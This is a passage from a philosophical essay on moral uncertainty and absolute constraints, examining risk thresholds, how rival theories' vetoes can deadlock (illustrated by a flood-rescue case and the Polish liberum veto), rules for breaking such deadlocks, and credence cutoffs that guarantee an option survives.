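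An absolutist who permits the first act has to object to one of the later steps. Tarsney objects to the step that removes the separate buttons. Someone who follows Aboodi and colleagues could accept that step and object to the one that reveals the names, since each of the ten then faces certain death instead of a 1% risk. But then killing ten people is permissible only as long as one avoids finding out who they are.

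### Comparing risks

All these replies try to find the right limit, or the right thing to apply it to. Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that the trouble comes from judging each act on its own. He proves that no absolutist rule that does this can meet four conditions at once:

- it gives a verdict on every act;
- it permits some acts that carry a risk;
- it forbids some acts that are not certain violations;
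- when the only two options are equally good and one is less wrongful, it permits that one alone.

A veto with a fixed limit fails the last condition. If the limit is 5% and the only options have risks of 6% and 60%, the veto removes both and gives no reason to prefer the 6% option. An absolutist rule that compares options can satisfy all four conditions. One such rule is lexical and ranks options first by their expected result for the constraint. When every option carries some risk, this rule selects the least risky one.

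The drawback is that tiny differences in risk decide almost every choice. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. The drive has a minute chance of killing someone. If lives have lexical priority over headaches, the friend must put up with the headache, and so must any number of other people.

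A less strict approach uses ordinary expected utility theory. Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that absolutists can use it to answer their critics. One way, which Lee-Stronach describes in *Morality, Uncertainty*, is to cap how much the good can count. When benefits compete with a constraint, each additional benefit adds less than the last, and the total never reaches the disvalue of a violation. The cap also limits the risks that benefits can justify. If a violation counts as −100 and all possible good could never count for more than 5, no benefit can justify a risk of 5% or more, but a large benefit can justify a smaller risk.

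Applied to the skiers, this works much like Hawley's reply. Suppose saving ten people counts for 4.5 and saving twenty for 4.8. One shot with a 4% risk has an expected disvalue of 4, so it is worth taking, but taking both shots is not, because their expected disvalue is at least 7.84. This does not break Huemer's principle, because the second shot is no longer appropriate once you have taken the first. But the second group of ten now counts for only 0.3 because you have already saved the first. Lee-Stronach explains the ceiling by saying that doing good has less moral value when one does it by wronging someone. That may explain why happiness produced by torturing a child counts for little, but it does not explain why the second ten people should matter less than the first ten.

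A ceiling helps in moral bargaining because the theory then gives every outcome an ordinary number as its score. The theory therefore satisfies the continuity axiom and can enter the Nash model without a substitute score, but it would still need a veto to protect anyone reliably.

### Ignoring abnormal outcomes

Martin Smith's own proposal keeps the lexical ranking but lets the agent ignore some risks before applying it. The obvious rule, which ignores any outcome with a probability below a limit such as one in five million, gives different results depending on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Suppose ten pills in a pile of ten million are poisoned, and you are thinking of giving a friend one at random for a headache. The chance of poisoning your friend is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if you count giving each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each outcome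 has a chance of only one in ten million, so you may ignore all ten.

He therefore decides which risks the agent may ignore by how abnormal they are, meaning how much explanation they would need if they happened. A fatal accident on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need an explanation, such as brakes that suddenly failed. Picking a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some needs no explanation, however large the pile. So the agent may drive to the pharmacy but may not hand over a pill from the pile, even if only one in a billion is poisoned.

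This measure also helps with combinations of acts. On Smith's rules, "either X or Y happens" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So if a wrongful killing would be abnormal enough to ignore in each of two independent acts, it is also abnormal enough to ignore in the pair, even though its probability is higher for the pair. A court that convicts only on evidence that would make a mistake surprising could therefore hear any number of cases, and a mistake in at least one of them would still be abnormal enough to ignore.

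But over a million trials it would almost certainly punish somebody innocent, and the measure would still allow it to ignore that outcome. Smith admits that his account can have this result. He suggests making the limit stricter when the stakes are high, and leaves a full answer to later work. The measure may also be too strict in the skiers' case. People often cause avalanches by accident, so unless there is specific evidence of malice, shooting an innocent skier would call for no special explanation. A veto based on abnormality would then block each shot even if the chance that the skier is innocent were only 4%.

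### Combining risk with credence

Someone deciding by moral bargaining is also unsure whether the constraint is real. Suppose a single skier has a 3% chance of being innocent, and you have 10% credence in the theory that absolutely forbids killing innocent threats. The other 90% is in utilitarianism, which favours shooting him to save ten people.

A veto rule has to consider these numbers separately. The 10% credence determines whether the theory gets a veto. If it does, the veto covers whatever the theory would forbid if it were true, which depends on the 3% and not on the 10%. If the theory's limit is 5%, it does not forbid the shot, so shooting remains an option in the bargaining. If the limit is 1%, the veto rules out the shot, whether it would save ten people or ten million.

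Multiplying the two probabilities instead would treat very different cases alike. The product is the chance that you would break a real constraint, which here is 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.3%. The following invented examples have the same product. They assume that a theory needs 5% credence for a veto and that the limit on risk is 1%.

| Credence in the constraint | Risk of breaking it | Product | Result under the veto |
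|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.3% | Blocked |
| 3% | 10% | 0.3% | Not blocked, because the theory has no veto |
| 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | Not blocked, because the risk is within the limit |

After multiplying the probabilities, the agent can naturally go on to weigh the result against the benefits. Huemer recommends this for risk. If a certain violation gives you a reason of finite weight W against an act, then a probability p of a violation gives you a reason of weight p × W. He sees this as the simplest way out of the whole problem, and it means giving up absolutism for a moderate theory. Multiplying by the agent's credence in the constraint as well gives a weight of 0.1 × 0.03 × W. If W is equivalent to the loss of a million lives, the constraint has the weight of 3,000 lives. Utilitarianism has 90% of the credence, so shooting the skier has the higher expected choiceworthiness once it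 would save more than about 3,333 people. For a certain killing, the figure was about 111,000. The constraint can now be outweighed at a threshold that varies with the two probabilities, which a veto was meant to prevent. Making W infinite would remove the threshold but bring back fanaticism.

The agent could instead ignore the benefits and compare the product of credence and risk with a fixed limit, but this still dilutes the constraint. If the limit were 5%, a theory with 10% credence could block only acts with a risk above 50%, and a theory with 5% credence could not block even an act that was certain to be murder.

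Tarsney would question the separation. He argues that stochastic dominance treats my doubts about what I said to Petunia in the same way as my doubts about whether a promise made on painkillers counts. Both matter only through their effect on whether the overall probability that I am obliged to help her reaches 50%. On that view, a theory with less than half the credence could never reach that threshold by itself, so it would have nothing like a veto. Anyone who wants to give minority theories a veto has to reject this treatment of moral doubt.

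One reason to treat the two numbers differently is that repeating the act raises the risk of killing an innocent person but not your credence in the constraint. Suppose you shoot one such skier after another, each with an independent 3% chance of being innocent. The risk that you have killed an innocent person is 5.91% after two shots and about 95% after a hundred. Your credence in the constraint is still 10%, because the theory is either true for all the shots or false for all of them. The product of the two is therefore only about 9.5% after a hundred shots and can never exceed 10%, so a 10% limit on the product would never forbid another shot.

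## What happens when several theories hold vetoes?

Vetoes that cause no trouble separately can together rule out every option worth taking. If they leave only the default option, which is usually doing nothing, the result is paralysis. If they rule out the default too, no option remains.

### The flood

In a hypothetical case, a flood is about to kill fifty people in a town. An engineer can save them by opening a gate that sends the water across a farm, but the farmer refuses to leave and will drown if he stays. The engineer could get him out first by lying that his daughter is in hospital or by dragging him away. The engineer knows the outcome of each option but divides credence among five moral theories. Three each have an absolute prohibition, and a fourth has an absolute duty to rescue people.

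| Option | Deaths | Theory that forbids it | Credence in that theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | Duty to Rescue | 20% |
| Open the gate with the farmer still there | 1 | No Killing | 30% |
| Lie to the farmer, then open the gate | 0 | No Lying | 10% |
| Remove the farmer by force, then open the gate | 0 | No Coercion | 15% |

The other 25% goes to a welfare theory, which has no veto. It ranks lying and force equally high, because both save everyone, and ranks doing nothing last. Assume also that each of the other four theories prefers the options that save the most lives among those it permits.

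Suppose first that only prohibitions carry a veto, so Duty to Rescue has none. Each of the three prohibitions vetoes a different rescue and allows the other two. Together they rule out all three, and the engineer stands by while fifty people drown. Someone certain of any one of the five theories would save the whole town and the farmer as well, so the engineer lets the town drown only because they are unsure which theory is true.

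This looks worse given the engineer's credences. Only No Lying forbids the lie, so the engineer is 90% confident that lying is permissible. Doing nothing is wrong according to both Duty to Rescue and the welfare theory, which together have 45% of the credence. The vetoes have therefore replaced an option that has a 10% chance of being wrong with one that has a 45% chance.

If Duty to Rescue also gets a veto, it rules out doing nothing, and the engineer has no option that complies with all four vetoes.

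### Prohibitions and duties to act

When theories veto only the acts they prohibit, doing nothing usually remains an option, though it may be a terrible one. A person who stands still kills nobody, tells no lies and coerces no one. A duty to act rules this option out. A prohibition can sometimes have the same effect. If an engineer has promised the town to open the gate, a prohibition on breaking promises requires the engineer to open it.

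In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), the philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that genuine rights can never conflict. They must be compossible, meaning that it is possible to fulfil all the duties they create. Palmer, in *A Review of Hillel Steiner’s An Essay on Rights*, uses this idea to defend the classical liberal rights to be left alone, which he thinks never clash, unlike rights to receive things. If I have a right to health care and a doctor has a right to liberty, for instance, someone has to decide whether the doctor must treat me.

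Steiner guarantees compossibility by defining every right as a property right over particular physical things at particular times, so that no two people have a claim to the same thing at the same moment. Schmidtz (1996), in *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*, illustrates the problem this solves with a florist whose duty to deliver flowers conflicts with her duty to return the rented van she needs to deliver them. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) argues that Steiner's condition is stricter than necessary, because two actions can use the same thing and still both be possible, as when two people read by the same lamp.

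Even Steiner's system has trouble with duties to act. Suppose a police officer has a duty to stop each of two crimes but can stop only one. Steiner concedes that the officer will fail to fulfill one of the duties, and asks whether any theory of justice can do better. Schmidtz replies that compossibility then doesn't guarantee what Steiner wanted it to.

The engineer could not use Steiner's method anyway. It makes the rights within one theory fit together, but in this case each of the engineer's theories is already free of internal conflict, and the conflict is between them. A supporter of No Lying has no reason to redraw the prohibition to make room for No Coercion, which that supporter thinks is false.

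Schmidtz doubts that even a single moral code needs rules that are all possible to follow together from the start. Children learn a simple rule against lying and modify it when they find that honesty would hurt someone for no good reason, and judges refine legal rights in the same way as disputes arise. If that is right, an agent can leave the vetoes as they are and deal with conflicts when they occur. But Schmidtz's examples involve revising a rule, which a theory with an absolute prohibition does not allow, so the agent needs a rule from outside the theories to settle conflicts.

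### Is the engineer in a moral dilemma?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a dilemma as a situation in which an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, calls these obligation dilemmas and distinguishes them from prohibition dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. He argues that the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against the possibility of prohibition dilemmas.

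None of the engineer's theories implies a prohibition dilemma, in which every option is forbidden, even though the vetoes together rule out all four options. Each theory with a veto permits three of the four, and the welfare theory permits two. Whichever theory is true, the engineer has a permissible option but doesn't know which options are permissible. Sayre-McCord treats this kind of ignorance as a different problem from a genuine dilemma.

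The difference affects how seriously to take the deadlock. A common argument against dilemmas combines two principles. The first is that people can do whatever they ought to do. The second, agglomeration, is that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, though the example of the two skiers casts doubt on it. Together, the principles imply that anyone who ought to do each of two things can do both. In a dilemma, doing both is impossible, so anyone who believes in dilemmas must reject at least one of the principles.

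Vetoes in effect apply agglomeration across rival theories, because they require the engineer to satisfy No Killing, No Lying, No Coercion and Duty to Rescue together. Agglomeration is plausible within one theory, because all of the theory's requirements would hold if it were true. But at most one of the rival theories is true, so their requirements aren't connected in this way. The engineer therefore has less reason to accept the deadlock than someone certain of a theory that contains dilemmas.

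The four vetoes can conflict in practice even though they are logically consistent. The philosopher Ruth Marcus suggested that a set of rules is consistent if there is a possible world where people could obey all of them in every circumstance. The vetoes pass this test because they would never conflict in a world without floods or stubborn farmers. But this does not help someone who faces the conflict in our world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' secrets and also be candid with the court.

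### How quickly the options run out

A simple model shows how conflict grows with the number of vetoes. Suppose an agent has ten options, and each theory with a veto has a 30% chance of forbidding any given option, independently of the other options and the other theories. An option survives n theories with probability 0.7^n. The chance that none of the ten survives is

(1 − 0.7^n)^10.

| Theories with a veto | Average number of options left | Chance that none is left |
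|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Almost zero |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 20 | Under 0.01 | 99% |

More options make a deadlock less likely. With a hundred options instead of ten, the chance that ten theories together veto every option falls from 75% to about 6%.

The model assumes that vetoes are independent, but most real moral theories forbid much the same things, such as murder and torture. If twenty theories all forbade the same three options out of ten, seven would remain. The model also treats doing nothing like any other option, although most prohibitions permit it. Both points suggest that deadlocks will be rarer than the table implies.

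Theories can also disagree more than chance would predict. In the flood, four theories each forbid one of the four options. If each theory had an independent 25% chance of forbidding each option, the chance of a deadlock would be about 22%. But each theory forbids a different option, so a deadlock is certain. This will tend to happen in emergencies, where every way of preventing a disaster involves some serious wrong and different theories treat different wrongs as absolute.

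### Sen's two readers

The economist Amartya Sen proved a related result in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He imagined two men, now usually called Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

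Sen then applies two modest principles. Each man should decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. And if both men prefer one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

| Comparison | Who decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it, or nobody does | Prude | Nobody |
| Lewd reads it, or nobody does | Lewd | Lewd |
| Prude reads it, or Lewd does | Both agree | Prude |

Every outcome loses to another, so none is best. Sen concluded that even a minimal respect for personal liberty can conflict with unanimous preference.

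For absolute constraints, this conflict mostly disappears. A constraint theory ranks everything it permits above everything it forbids. It therefore ranks any option it vetoes below every option that no theory vetoes, so the theories cannot all prefer the vetoed option. In the flood, four of the five theories prefer lying to doing nothing, but No Lying does not. Prude is different because he has a right not to read the book but would rather read it than let Lewd read it.

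Sen's problem does arise for theories that aim to minimise violations. In the earlier example, utilitarianism and such a theory both favoured pushing George in exchange for preventing two murders. A veto covering only the push would block that deal.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) that rights can conflict even without the principle about unanimous preference. Suppose two neighbours may each paint their own house white or yellow. One wants the houses to match, and the other wants them to differ. If both houses are white, the second neighbour repaints theirs yellow. The first then switches to yellow to match, the second goes back to white, and so on. Whatever the combination of colours, one of the neighbours would use their right to repaint to reject it.

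This is closer to an empty option set, since the rights alone rule out every outcome. But the neighbours can't settle on an outcome because what each wants depends on what the other does. The engineer's case is simpler. No Killing forbids drowning the farmer whatever the other theories favour, and the four prohibited acts happen to be the only four available.

Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights. Prude would give up his right not to read the book once he saw that insisting on that right would lead to Lewd reading the book. For a theory, waiving a right would mean trading away or giving up its veto. A theory with a strict side constraint would never do that, so Gibbard's solution doesn't help the engineer.

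In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick replied to Sen that rights fix some features of the world rather than rank outcomes for society. Society may then choose among what remains. Once Prude declines to read the book and Lewd reads it, society has nothing left to decide. The two could still agree on a different arrangement, but nobody may impose one on them.

That closely resembles removing forbidden options before bargaining, so Nozick's reply fits a veto better than it fits most voting systems. His reply also depends on rights being compossible, as he assumed, meaning that everyone can exercise their rights together. Prude and Lewd each control only their own reading, so some outcome must remain after both have chosen. Theories that hold vetoes have no such separate areas of control. They all judge the same act by the same engineer, so nothing ensures that an option remains.

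### A parliament where one member could say no

The Sejm, the parliament of Poland and Lithuania, provides some historical evidence about what happens when every participant has a veto. Under a law of 1505, the king could not proclaim anything new without the common consent of the senators and deputies. For more than a century, common consent did not require literal unanimity. Biblioteka Sejmowa's *550-lecie Parlamentaryzmu Rzeczypospolitej* (2019) recounts that thirty of the 136 deputies present walked out in protest in 1590, but the others carried on and nobody questioned the laws they passed.

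In 1652 the Sejm respected one deputy's objection to extending its session, and in 1669 a single deputy's objection ended a session early for the first time. The right to block the Sejm this way became known as the *liberum veto*, or free veto. Zielińska counts the broken Sejms under five kings in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*. The last row of the table below comes from Perłakowski's *Between Liberty and Crisis* (2021). Perłakowski names fourteen Sejms under Augustus III, of which only the one in 1736 passed any laws.

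| King | Sejms | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III (1587–1632) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Władysław IV (1632–1648) | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| John Casimir (1648–1668) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Michael (1669–1673) | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| John III (1674–1696) | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Augustus III (1733–1763) | 14 | 13 | 93% |

Under Augustus II, who reigned between the last two kings in the table, the Sejm had mixed results but still passed some important laws.

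Sejms also failed for reasons other than the veto. According to Biblioteka Sejmowa, nine of the forty Sejms between 1550 and 1600 ended without result, at a time when the Sejm usually ignored individual objections. Some later Sejms also failed without a formal veto, as in 1746, when the opposition dragged out the debates and then refused to continue by candlelight. But failure went from occasional to almost certain after the Sejm began to treat one objection as decisive.

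Much of this does not carry over to moral theories. A deputy could object to anything for any reason, and many acted for powerful nobles or for foreign states that wanted to keep the country weak. Nobody can bribe a moral theory, and a constraint theory can veto only what it forbids. One deputy's objection could also undo a whole session's work, whereas a moral veto removes a single option. The two kinds of veto are more alike when an agent bargains over whole packages, because a veto on one part then blocks the rest.

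The Sejm's veto was also less absolute in practice than in theory. The historian Mindaugas Šapoka, in ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*, writes that an objector had no chance without influential backers, and that the Sejm could pretend not to hear a deputy from a minor district. When a Sejm failed, local assemblies took the most urgent decisions. He doubts that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the state, which its neighbours had fully partitioned by 1795. The engineer has no equivalent of the local assemblies, so a deadlock in that case may do more damage than many of the Sejm's did.

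A different danger with modern vetoes is that parties may use them on matters they were not meant to cover. Northern Ireland's Assembly allows members to lodge a "petition of concern", originally meant to protect the vital interests of its two main communities. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) counts 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. Some concerned matters such as the Irish language and flags, but nineteen were about welfare reform and five about same-sex marriage, neither of which the paper regards as a vital communal interest. The parties had an incentive to stretch the definition of a vital interest.

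Moral theories have no such incentive, but an agent still has to interpret them, and a broad interpretation creates more vetoes. The engineer might read No Killing as banning only intended deaths. The farmer's death would be a side effect of saving the town, so the theory would permit opening the gate. In the version where only prohibitions have a veto, one person would then die instead of fifty.

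### Choosing the option with the least credence against it

An agent who reaches a deadlock can adopt a rule for overriding some of the vetoes. The simplest rule is to add up the credence in the theories that veto each option and choose the option with the lowest total. In the flood, the totals are 10% for lying, 15% for force, 20% for doing nothing and 30% for opening the gate on the farmer. The engineer therefore lies, and everyone survives.

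The result depends only on credence, not on how serious each wrong is. If the engineer had 10% credence in No Killing and 30% in No Lying, the rule would select drowning the farmer, even though a lie would save him. Absolutists wanted a veto because it would protect people without being weighed against anything, but under this rule the agent weighs the vetoes against one another by the total credence behind each.

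The rule also does not help with paralysis. When only prohibitions have a veto, the credence against doing nothing is zero, so the rule keeps that option and the town drowns. Any rule that applies only when every option is vetoed has the same problem. If Duty to Rescue also has a veto, every option is vetoed, and the rule can then save the town. But if that theory had only 5% credence, doing nothing would again have the least credence against it, and the rule would choose it.

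To avoid paralysis as well, the engineer could apply the rule only to the three rescues whenever doing nothing would be disastrous. The rule would again select the lie. But the engineer would then be overriding prohibitions because doing so would do good, and an absolute constraint rules that out.

### Applying the vetoes in order

Another rule starts with the theory that has the most credence and works down, skipping any veto that would leave nothing:

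1. No Killing (30%) removes opening the gate on the farmer.
2. Duty to Rescue (20%) removes doing nothing.
3. No Coercion (15%) removes force.
4. No Lying (10%) would remove the only option left, so the engineer skips it.

The engineer lies again. The two rules agree here but can differ when one option breaks several constraints. Suppose the only way to save the farmer is to trick him into a van and lock him in, which involves lying and coercion. The combined credence against this is 25%, and the credence against doing nothing is 20%, so under the first rule the engineer lets the town drown. Under the second, No Killing and Duty to Rescue remove the other two options first, so the engineer skips the last two vetoes, tricks the farmer and saves everyone.

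The second rule gives larger theories something like lexical priority over smaller ones, because No Coercion and No Lying cannot combine against Duty to Rescue. However, its results depend on how finely the agent divides theories. Suppose the 30% credence in No Killing is spread evenly over four theories that forbid killing for different reasons. Each has 7.5%, less than No Lying. The other three vetoes now come first and remove doing nothing, force and the lie. The engineer then skips all four vetoes on killing and drowns the farmer, although the total credence against killing has not changed. It would be better to rank the prohibitions by the total credence behind each.

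Ranking also fails when a single theory forbids every option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, he will have both killed. A theory that absolutely forbids giving up a child to be killed and also forbids letting both die would veto all three options: giving up either child or refusing to choose. Ignoring its veto entirely would allow refusal again, which is clearly the worst option for the children. Many opponents of dilemmas would say that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other. The agent could reach the same answer by letting the theory remove its worst options first and stopping before it removes all that remain.

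### Suspending every veto

The Sejm's own remedy was the confederation, a special session that decided by majority vote, which made the *liberum veto* practically impossible to use. The Sejm of 1788 to 1792 used this procedure, and in 1791 it adopted a constitution that replaced the veto with majority voting. An agent could similarly suspend all vetoes during a deadlock and let the theories bargain over the full set of options.

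Suppose the engineer uses the Nash model with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point. For simplicity, score an option 0 on a constraint theory that forbids it and 1 on a constraint theory that permits it, and let the welfare theory score it by lives saved. The best lottery gives no chance to doing nothing or to drowning the farmer. If the engineer lies with probability q and otherwise uses force, No Lying gains 1 − q, No Coercion gains q, and the other theories get their best scores. The solution maximises

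(1 − q)^0.1 × q^0.15,

which gives q = 0.6. The engineer should therefore lie with probability 60% and use force with probability 40%.

Nobody dies in either case, but the farmer is safe only because other options are available. If the engineer could not reach him in time, the only choice would be between opening the gate and doing nothing. No Killing has 30% credence, while Duty to Rescue and the welfare theory have 45% between them. On the same scores, the bargaining solution is to open the gate, and so drown the farmer, with probability 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. Suspending the vetoes therefore leaves No Killing as weak as it was before it had a veto, in the kind of case where absolutists most want protection.

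However, if disagreement meant doing nothing, then under the Nash model each prohibition could still block the rescue it forbids, so suspending the vetoes would make no difference.

### Drawing lots and buying time

The engineer could instead draw lots among the four options. If each option is equally likely, there is a 25% chance that fifty people die and a 25% chance that the farmer dies. A lottery that looks fairer could make each option's chance inversely proportional to the credence against it. The chances would then be 40% for lying, about 27% for force, 20% for doing nothing and about 13% for drowning the farmer. That still leaves a one in five chance of losing the town, even though two of the options would save everyone.

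Drawing lots makes more sense when the options are equally bad, as they may be for Sophie, who has the same reasons to save each child. It also works only if no theory can veto the draw. If No Killing forbids any act with more than a 1% risk of killing an innocent person, it forbids entering either lottery, so the engineer would have to overrule the theory before drawing lots.

| Rule | What the engineer does in the flood | What decides |
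|---|---|---|
| Least credence against | Lies | The total credence behind each veto |
| Vetoes in order of credence | Lies | The ranking of theories by credence |
| All vetoes suspended | Lies (60%) or uses force (40%) | Bargaining, then chance |
| Equal lots | Any of the four options, at 25% each | Chance |

When a decision can wait, a veto could delay an option instead of removing it. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* describes a Belgian rule of this kind, called the alarm bell. If either of the two language groups in the federal House of Representatives thinks a proposal threatens its vital interests, it can suspend the proposal for thirty days. Meanwhile, a cabinet with equal numbers from both groups must look for a solution that all its members accept. If the cabinet fails, the government will almost certainly have to resign. The groups have rarely used the procedure.

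An agent could use the delay to look for an option that no theory forbids. With a month's warning, the engineer might buy the farm or find a friend who could honestly persuade the farmer to go. Limiting which theories get a veto would also prevent some deadlocks. But if the delay ends without a new option, the engineer still has to choose which prohibition to break, and needs one of the other rules to make that choice.

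## How much credence should a veto require?

An agent can prevent many deadlocks by giving a veto only to theories in which it has enough credence. Without a minimum, a theory that the agent gives a one-in-a-million chance of being true can block anything it forbids. A credence cutoff is the minimum credence a theory needs to get a veto, or the minimum total credence that the theories forbidding an act need for the agent to rule it out.

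### When is a rule fanatical?

Fanaticism means control by a theory with very little credence, but "very little" is vague. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such, Criado and Modgil therefore define fanaticism by degrees. They call a set of theories dominant if the agent ranks the options as if it believed only those theories, and would rank the options differently without those theories. A decision rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, some set of theories with a combined credence of at most k would be dominant if added. They call a rule "Pascalian" if it is k-fanatical for every k, however small.

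Tie-breaking doesn't count as fanaticism under this definition, which requires that a theory with little credence could determine any decision. If two theories with nearly all the credence balance exactly, a third with 1% may settle the choice, and that seems reasonable.

In their example, a firefighting robot has time for only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room. Four people live in the left room, and there is an even chance they are home. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the left room because the robot would save two people there on average. It has 1% credence in a deontological theory on which it must save the person it knows to be in danger.

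| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The paper compares four rules, including maximin, the trimmed mean and the highest median. Maximin picks the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores, up to a share k of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. The highest median picks the option whose median score, weighted by credence, is highest.

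| Rule | Robot's choice | How fanatical the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Right | Pascalian |
| Maximin | Right | Pascalian |
| Trimmed mean, with k at 10% | Left | Only for credences above 10% |
| Highest median | Left | Not at all |

The median avoids fanaticism but has a serious drawback, because a theory with 51% credence settles every decision, however much is at stake according to the other theories. Szabo and colleagues lean towards trimming a moderate share from the extremes instead.

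They do not discuss vetoes, but we can infer how their definition would apply. Suppose an agent's theories would together choose option X, and none of them vetoes option Y. Now add a theory with one-in-a-million credence that forbids everything except Y. If every theory has a veto, the agent must choose Y. This would happen however low the new theory's credence was, so in such cases a veto without a credence cutoff is as fanatical as expected choiceworthiness. The one limit is that if another theory vetoes Y, the new theory can only cause a deadlock.

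A cutoff works much like trimming. If the cutoff is 10%, a theory with 9% credence takes part in the bargain without a veto, while a theory with 10% can still control the decision. This assumes that the disagreement point doesn't already give small theories a veto, as it can when disagreement means doing nothing.

### Cutoffs in the flood

In the flood case, the engineer had 30% credence in No Killing, 20% in Duty to Rescue, 15% in No Coercion and 10% in No Lying. Each theory forbade one of the four options. Suppose a theory has a veto if the engineer's credence in it is at least some cutoff.

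| Cutoff | Theories with a veto | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All four | None |
| 15% | No Killing, Duty to Rescue, No Coercion | Lying |
| 20% | No Killing, Duty to Rescue | Lying, force |
| 25% | No Killing | Lying, force, doing nothing |
| 35% | None | All four |

If the engineer bargains from each theory's worst outcome, the last three rows all lead to a 60% chance of lying and a 40% chance of using force. Any cutoff above 10% therefore saves everyone.

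The choice of cutoff matters much more if the engineer can't reach the farmer in time and must either drown him or let the town drown. With a cutoff of 20% or less, the vetoes rule out both options. Between 20% and 30%, only No Killing has a veto, so fifty people die. Above 30%, no theory has a veto, and the bargain gives a 60% chance of opening the gate. The engineer can't work out which cutoff is right from the facts of the flood.

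With any fixed cutoff, a small drop in credence can also remove a veto, as when George lost his protection because the agent's credence fell from 12% to 8%. This can happen even if the agent hasn't changed their mind about the theory. Suppose the cutoff is 10% and the engineer hears of a new moral theory about the treatment of animals, which has no bearing on the flood. The engineer gives it 1% credence and scales the other theories down proportionally to make room. No Lying falls from 10% to 9.9% and loses its veto, so the engineer may now tell the lie, on which fifty lives depend.

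### Splitting a theory

A cutoff for each theory has a second fault. Suppose an agent has 12% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids torture, and the cutoff is 10%. The agent then learns that the theory has two versions, one basing the prohibition on human dignity and the other on consent, and gives each 6%. Neither version has a veto, although the agent is as confident as before that torture is absolutely wrong.

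The remedy is to add up the credence against each act and compare the total with the cutoff. Both versions forbid torture, so the total is still 12% and the agent still rules torture out. The veto then belongs to whatever group of theories forbids the act. Ten theories with 1% credence each could block an act they all forbid. This seems right, because the agent is 10% sure that the act is absolutely wrong.

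Adding up the credences sometimes blocks more options than a separate cutoff does, and never fewer. In the version of the flood where the engineer could save the farmer only by tricking him into a van and locking him in, No Lying and No Coercion both forbid the trick. With a separate cutoff of 20%, neither theory has a veto, so the engineer may trick him. With a summed cutoff of 20%, their combined credence of 25% is enough to veto the trick. Doing nothing and opening the gate are also vetoed, with credences of 20% and 30% against them, so no options remain. Summing therefore fixes the splitting problem but can cause a deadlock that separate cutoffs avoid.

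### A cutoff that always leaves an option

How high must a summed cutoff be to rule out deadlock altogether? Suppose there are n options and each theory forbids at most m of them. The following derivation needs only addition:

1. For each option, add up the credence in the theories that forbid it. Then add these totals together.
2. A theory with credence p contributes p once for each option it forbids, which is at most p × m. Since the credences add up to 1, the grand total is at most m.
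3. If the credence against every option reached the cutoff c, the grand total would be at least n × c.
4. Every option can therefore be out only if n × c is no more than m, which means that c is no more than m/n.

If there are n options and each theory forbids at most m of them, a cutoff above m/n always leaves at least one option. In the flood, each theory forbids one option in four, so any cutoff above 25% would be safe however the engineer divided the credences. A cutoff of exactly 25% would not be safe, because four theories with 25% each could rule out all four options. With ten options and theories that forbid at most three each, any cutoff above 30% is safe.

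Even a theory that forbids every option does not undermine the guarantee if the agent gives it little credence, because Step 2 works equally well with the credence-weighted average number of forbidden options. Suppose theories with 99% of the credence each forbid three of ten options, and a theory with the remaining 1% forbids all ten. The average is then 3.07, so the guarantee holds for any cutoff above 30.7%.

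The guarantee ensures only that at least one option survives the vetoes. That option may be to do nothing while a town drowns, so the guarantee does not rule out paralysis.

*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) proves a similar result for elections in which people approve or disapprove of each candidate. If a group has more than a quarter of the votes and each member disapproves of at most a quarter of the candidates, a suitable rule guarantees that at least one member approves of the winner. No rule can guarantee this to groups of every smaller size. The ordinary rule, under which the candidate with the most approvals wins, corresponds to choosing the option with the least credence against it. It gives the group much weaker protection, since the group might need more than 57% of the votes for the same guarantee if other voters disapprove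 of far more candidates.

Their best rule gives each voter one unit of opposition to spread evenly over the candidates they disapprove of, and the candidate with the least opposition wins. It achieves the best possible guarantee for every level of disapproval at once. Applied to moral theories, it would give more force to theories that forbid fewer options. Suppose a theory with 40% credence forbids options A, B and C, a theory with 30% forbids only D, and the rest of the agent's credence forbids nothing. A, B and C would each receive about 13% opposition, while D would receive 30%.

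| | Credence against | Opposition when spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
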